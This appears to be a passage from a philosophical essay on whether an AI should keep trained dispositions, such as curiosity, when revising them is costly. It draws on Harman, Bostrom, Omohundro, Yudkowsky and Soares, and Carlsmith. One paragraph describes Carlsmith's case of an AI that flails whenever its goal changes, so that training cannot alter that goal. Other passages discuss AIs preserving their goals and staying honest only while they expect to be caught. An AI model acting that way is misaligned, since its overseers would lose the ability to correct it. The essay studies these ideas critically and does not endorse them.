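The standing objection to Harman is that saved effort is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, by Gertken and Kiesewetter, says the distinction between right and wrong kinds of reasons first came up in debates about value, where some philosophers wanted to define a valuable thing as one that we have reason to favour. A demon that threatens to torture you unless you admire it is a problem for this definition, because the threat gives you a reason to admire the demon but does not make it admirable. Saved effort looks similar, since it is a benefit of leaving a belief alone and not a sign that the belief is true.

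On the usual account, the right kind of reason concerns the object of an attitude, and the wrong kind concerns the state of having it. The cost of revision would then always be the wrong kind, because it is content-neutral. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* argues that this account fails, because some good reasons against a belief or an intention concern the state. For example, a doctor who expects a test result tomorrow seems to have a good reason not to settle on a diagnosis today, although the missing result is not evidence about the patient. This helps Harman only a little, because the doctor waits to get the diagnosis right, and saving effort does not serve that aim.

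An impulse cannot be true or false, but it may still have a standard to meet. Fear cannot be true or false, yet it is out of place when there is no danger, even if somebody pays you to feel it. Intentions have a standard too. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. Many philosophers think you could not form the intention, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

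The AI is deciding whether to keep a standing disposition to become curious. That disposition may be worth keeping even if curiosity about a particular file is a mistake because the file contains nothing worth knowing. Similarly, a smoke alarm is wrong whenever burnt toast sets it off, but its setting may be right if a less sensitive one would miss fires. We judge the setting by its long-run results and by how much trouble it would be to change. If dispositions are like this, the effort of changing one is an ordinary reason to keep it, and the cost-of-revision argument fits dispositions better than the beliefs it was made for.

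The cost-of-revision argument fits some dispositions better than others. If an AI opens too many files because it overestimates how useful they will be, its estimates are beliefs, and the effort saved by not revising them cannot make them accurate.

The better fit also weakens the argument. Harman could let saved effort decide which questions people reopen without weighing it against the evidence, because effort and evidence are different kinds of reason. But the hours an impulse wastes and the hours needed to remove it can be compared directly, so an AI that knows both figures has no good reason to ignore either. The AI should count the effort of removal in its decision and can't use it as a reason to avoid deciding. An AI may still reasonably decline to examine every disposition it has, but that saves the effort of searching rather than revising.

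### Flawed origins

Harman permits you to keep a belief only until it is positively undermined. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is native to Australia, but you no longer have any justification for it.

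Likewise, Harman no longer permits an AI to keep its curiosity if its training log shows that a faulty grading program rewarded that curiosity. The only remaining reason to keep it is the effort of removing it, so the AI has to weigh that effort against the benefit of removal. The careful model in the earlier example would find that removal is worth 240 hours and takes 171, so it should remove the curiosity.

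A defender of the impulse can reply that learning where its curiosity came from doesn't show the AI that the curiosity is bad. A woman who took up running to impress a man she no longer likes need not stop running. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about goals in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will notice that having this goal leads to more of them, so by its own standards the goal is working well. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but few of us think we should therefore spend all our time at sperm or egg donor clinics.

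According to Dale and Saad, showing that a different history would have produced a different rule of etiquette does not discredit the rule, because our attitudes determine what is polite. If an AI's values also depend only on its attitudes, there may be nothing for them to get wrong. Dale and Saad doubt that this protects moral values so easily, since most people who think morality depends on attitudes still want to allow for moral mistakes.

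The reply is therefore strongest for things that an AI values for their own sake. The AI in the curiosity example values its impulse only as a rough substitute for a calculation, and the impulse's origin is evidence of how good a substitute it is. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the impulse is a defect, and then finds the faulty grading program, a discovery three times as likely if the impulse is defective as if it is sound. The chance of a defect rises to 56%. With the gains and losses from the earlier example, the expected benefit of removal goes from −60 hours to about +98. The impulse is now probably a defect, and the AI should keep it only because removing it would take 171 hours, which is more than the expected benefit.

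It is not always clear whether an agent values something as a means or for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who has driven the same route to the shops a hundred times may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away. If an AI had come to enjoy unfamiliar files in the same way, the faulty grading program would be no stronger an objection than the runner's old crush.

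An AI could also take the argument from origins too far. All training has some flaws, so an AI that dropped every disposition with a flawed origin would have little left to judge by. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument threatens a large part of what someone believes, conservative norms may justify rejecting it. This reason for conservatism doesn't depend on the effort of revision. A narrower argument can also spread. In their example, an AI might learn to give up prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal instincts, and then give up sound beliefs about the importance of friends and family, which come from the same instincts.

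### Whose losses count

Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that handloom weavers may have had good reason to oppose mechanical looms, which made cloth cheaper to produce but would make their skills worthless. The cost of a change depends on whose values we use to measure it, so one AI can lose more than another from the same edit to a network.

Suppose that removing an AI's curiosity would gain it 200 hours, but would also make it less honest and a worse programmer, and that the worse programming would lose it 50 hours. If the AI cares about honesty, it might be willing to give up 300 hours to stay as honest as it is, so it should keep its curiosity. If it doesn't care about honesty, it counts only the 50 hours and removes its curiosity. Curiosity is equally entangled with honesty in both cases, but the entanglement protects curiosity only if the AI wants to stay honest.

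Sharing weights with an ability protects a disposition more dependably. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that being able to predict the results of experiments helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so nearly every AI has a reason not to damage that ability. If honesty shared weights with the ability to keep track of what is true, even an AI with no interest in honesty would have a reason to keep it, but only until it found a way to separate the two.

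An AI that doesn't care about honesty may also have indirect reasons to stay honest. Users who catch it lying may complain, and the company may then retrain it. This protects its honesty somewhat, but only while it expects people to catch its lies.

At present, companies make most decisions about which dispositions to remove, and they count different losses than their users do. If users enjoy flattery and pay for more of it, the company may treat its removal as a loss, while a user who put their savings into a bad business plan that the model praised would have gained from it. Whether removing a disposition would do too much harm therefore depends on whose gains and losses we count.

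### A reason that protects everything equally

The cost of revision doesn't depend on whether a disposition is good or bad, so it favours keeping an AI's cruelty as much as its kindness if both are equally hard to remove. A defender can answer that the AI would still treat them differently, since 171 hours may be too much to spend on removing mild curiosity but is little compared with the harm of dangerous medical advice. This is a good answer for an AI that compares costs with benefits, but it isn't available to one that uses Harman's rule to avoid the comparison.

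Feldman makes a related point about Harman's treatment of decisions. People may not need to spend much time working out the many consequences of an ordinary action, but they still can't ignore the ones they foresee. Similarly, an AI might be excused for not having looked for signs of flattery in its work. But once it knows that its flattery leads people into bad investments, it has to take that harm into account.

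A reason based on the difficulty of removal also disappears when removal becomes easy enough. Suppose that removing an impulse would bring a benefit worth 120 hours of work but takes 171, so the AI keeps it. If better tools reduce the work to 100 hours, the AI should remove the impulse, although it is no worse than before. If the AI had endorsed the impulse, the hours needed to remove it would have made no difference. Anyone who hopes that an AI will stay kind because kindness is hard to remove is therefore relying on a difficulty that AI research may reduce.

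Even if the cost of revision only delays a disposition's removal, the delay can last as long as the agent does. Some households live with a squeaky stair until they move out, always meaning to fix it when they have time. If a company plans to retire a model in two years, the cost of revision has to stay high only until then for the disposition to last the model's lifetime. That cost may rise as further training makes more behaviours depend on the same weights.

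An AI might also raise the cost of revision deliberately, by entangling a goal with its performance. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI that wants to protect its goal of making paperclips from further training. It could adopt a policy of checking whether it still has that goal and flailing uselessly if it does not. Changing the goal would then ruin its performance, so training would avoid changing it. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any AI that is not far more capable than people, because training might delete the policy and because the policy would have to react to even tiny changes in the goal. If the scheme worked, the cost of changing the goal would be real, but it could hardly be the AI's reason for keeping the goal, since the AI created that cost because it already wanted to keep the goal.

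### What reflection does to trained impulses

Whether AIs will keep the impulses that training gives them is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the cost of removing them.

One answer is that agents preserve their goals by default. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that self-improving systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and will then protect those functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. The change is a disaster by the agent's original standards, so the agent has good reason to prevent it. The argument applies to agents that foresee what a change will do and judge the result by their present goals. An agent that judged the future by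 the goals it would have then might switch to goals that were easier to satisfy.

This argument does not protect curiosity in an AI that values it only as a means. Bostrom notes that the argument covers only final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. Omohundro expects an AI to remove all its irrationalities, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He seems to think this condition will usually hold, because the work of making a system more efficient is finite and the system then performs better forever. A mistake could also last forever, so he expects AIs to study themselves in detail before changing anything.

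Bostrom is less sure that AIs would remove every irrationality. A clever bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little from the inconsistency and may save effort by leaving it alone. Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to guard against possible threats as well as existing ones. That makes their weaknesses matter more, but how much more depends on how likely the threats are.

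Both allow an exception when resources are limited. An agent then has a reason to delete any part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. An AI that only sorts tax records, for example, might delete its elaborate preferences about whales. This is like clutter avoidance applied to goals, though Omohundro thinks such cases are unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to remove impulses that it does not endorse. Their best argument is that an AI can judge itself only by its existing preferences, and nothing guarantees that these include a fondness for its own impulses. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they suggest that reflection might undo all of the engineers' progress towards humane goals "in an afternoon", which assumes that the AI can act on its decision very quickly.

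They do not think today's AIs can do this, but they expect AIs to gain the ability eventually, perhaps by learning to understand their own weights or by designing a new AI that is easier to understand. Fan and colleagues' model is a small step toward the first. The second would avoid the old network's entanglement, and the effort would instead go into building the new AI.

Their argument also leaves out the time it takes to use the replacement. Suppose an AI comes across 1,000 unfamiliar files a month and takes a minute to calculate whether each is worth opening. The calculations take about 17 hours, while the impulse wastes only ten. In an example from *Scheming AIs*, a bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who has to reason explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail in another market. An AI with limited resources should therefore endorse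 an impulse that saves more time than it wastes, even if removing it would take no effort. But if each calculation took a second, the total would be about 17 minutes, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be right.

Carlsmith questions whether an AI could remove an impulse so neatly. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A clean agent has a goal in one place and general machinery for pursuing goals in another, so changing the goal leaves the machinery intact. In a messy agent, the goals emerge from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that also support its abilities. People are somewhere in between. They can work towards almost any goal they are given, but may also take a cookie as they pass the jar without having decided to. Changing a messy AI's curiosity might mean changing its tastes and habits of attention as well, which would make the revision much more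 disruptive.

Messiness also makes goals harder to preserve. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts the altruist's brain after every success and failure, to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith doubts that this would change only the altruist's skill at stacking. The altruist would probably come to love good brickwork and might lose interest in giving the money away. An agent that could not tolerate any change to its goals might achieve very little under such conditions, so he finds it plausible that AIs will accept small changes. An AI that wants paperclips might accept a change to wanting blue paperclips, since the main loss would be the cost of the paint.

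In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to inconsistent preferences. Even if they put an agent at a disadvantage, the pressure to remove them depends on how much harm they do. People who want to be more successful often gain more from going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than from making their preferences more consistent. This argument is persuasive for an AI with limited time and many other ways to improve, but less so for one that can run thousands of trials on copies of itself, because that AI could make those other improvements and also make its preferences more consistent.

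The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that AIs might often amend even their final goals, if nobody can build a highly intelligent AI around a fixed utility function and practical AIs are instead confused about their goals, as people are, and have to work them out by something like philosophical reasoning. People do change their values this way. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who once saw no reason to care about the enslavement of strangers and later decided that it mattered. Dale and Saad expect advanced AIs to encounter arguments that their values have discreditable origins, and warn that an AI might change its values in response, especially if it met no such arguments during training. But Dai's suggestion depends on real confusion, because an AI that simply wanted paperclips would have no reason to care where that goal came from.

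On this view, changing one's values seems hard mainly because of the thinking involved, and the cost of changing weights matters little. That makes sense if an AI can act on its new values while its old impulses remain. Someone who becomes a vegetarian out of conviction may crave bacon for years without eating any. If AIs are similar, reasoning can change what an AI endorses long before anyone retrains it, and the cost of retraining determines only how long it has to override the old impulses.
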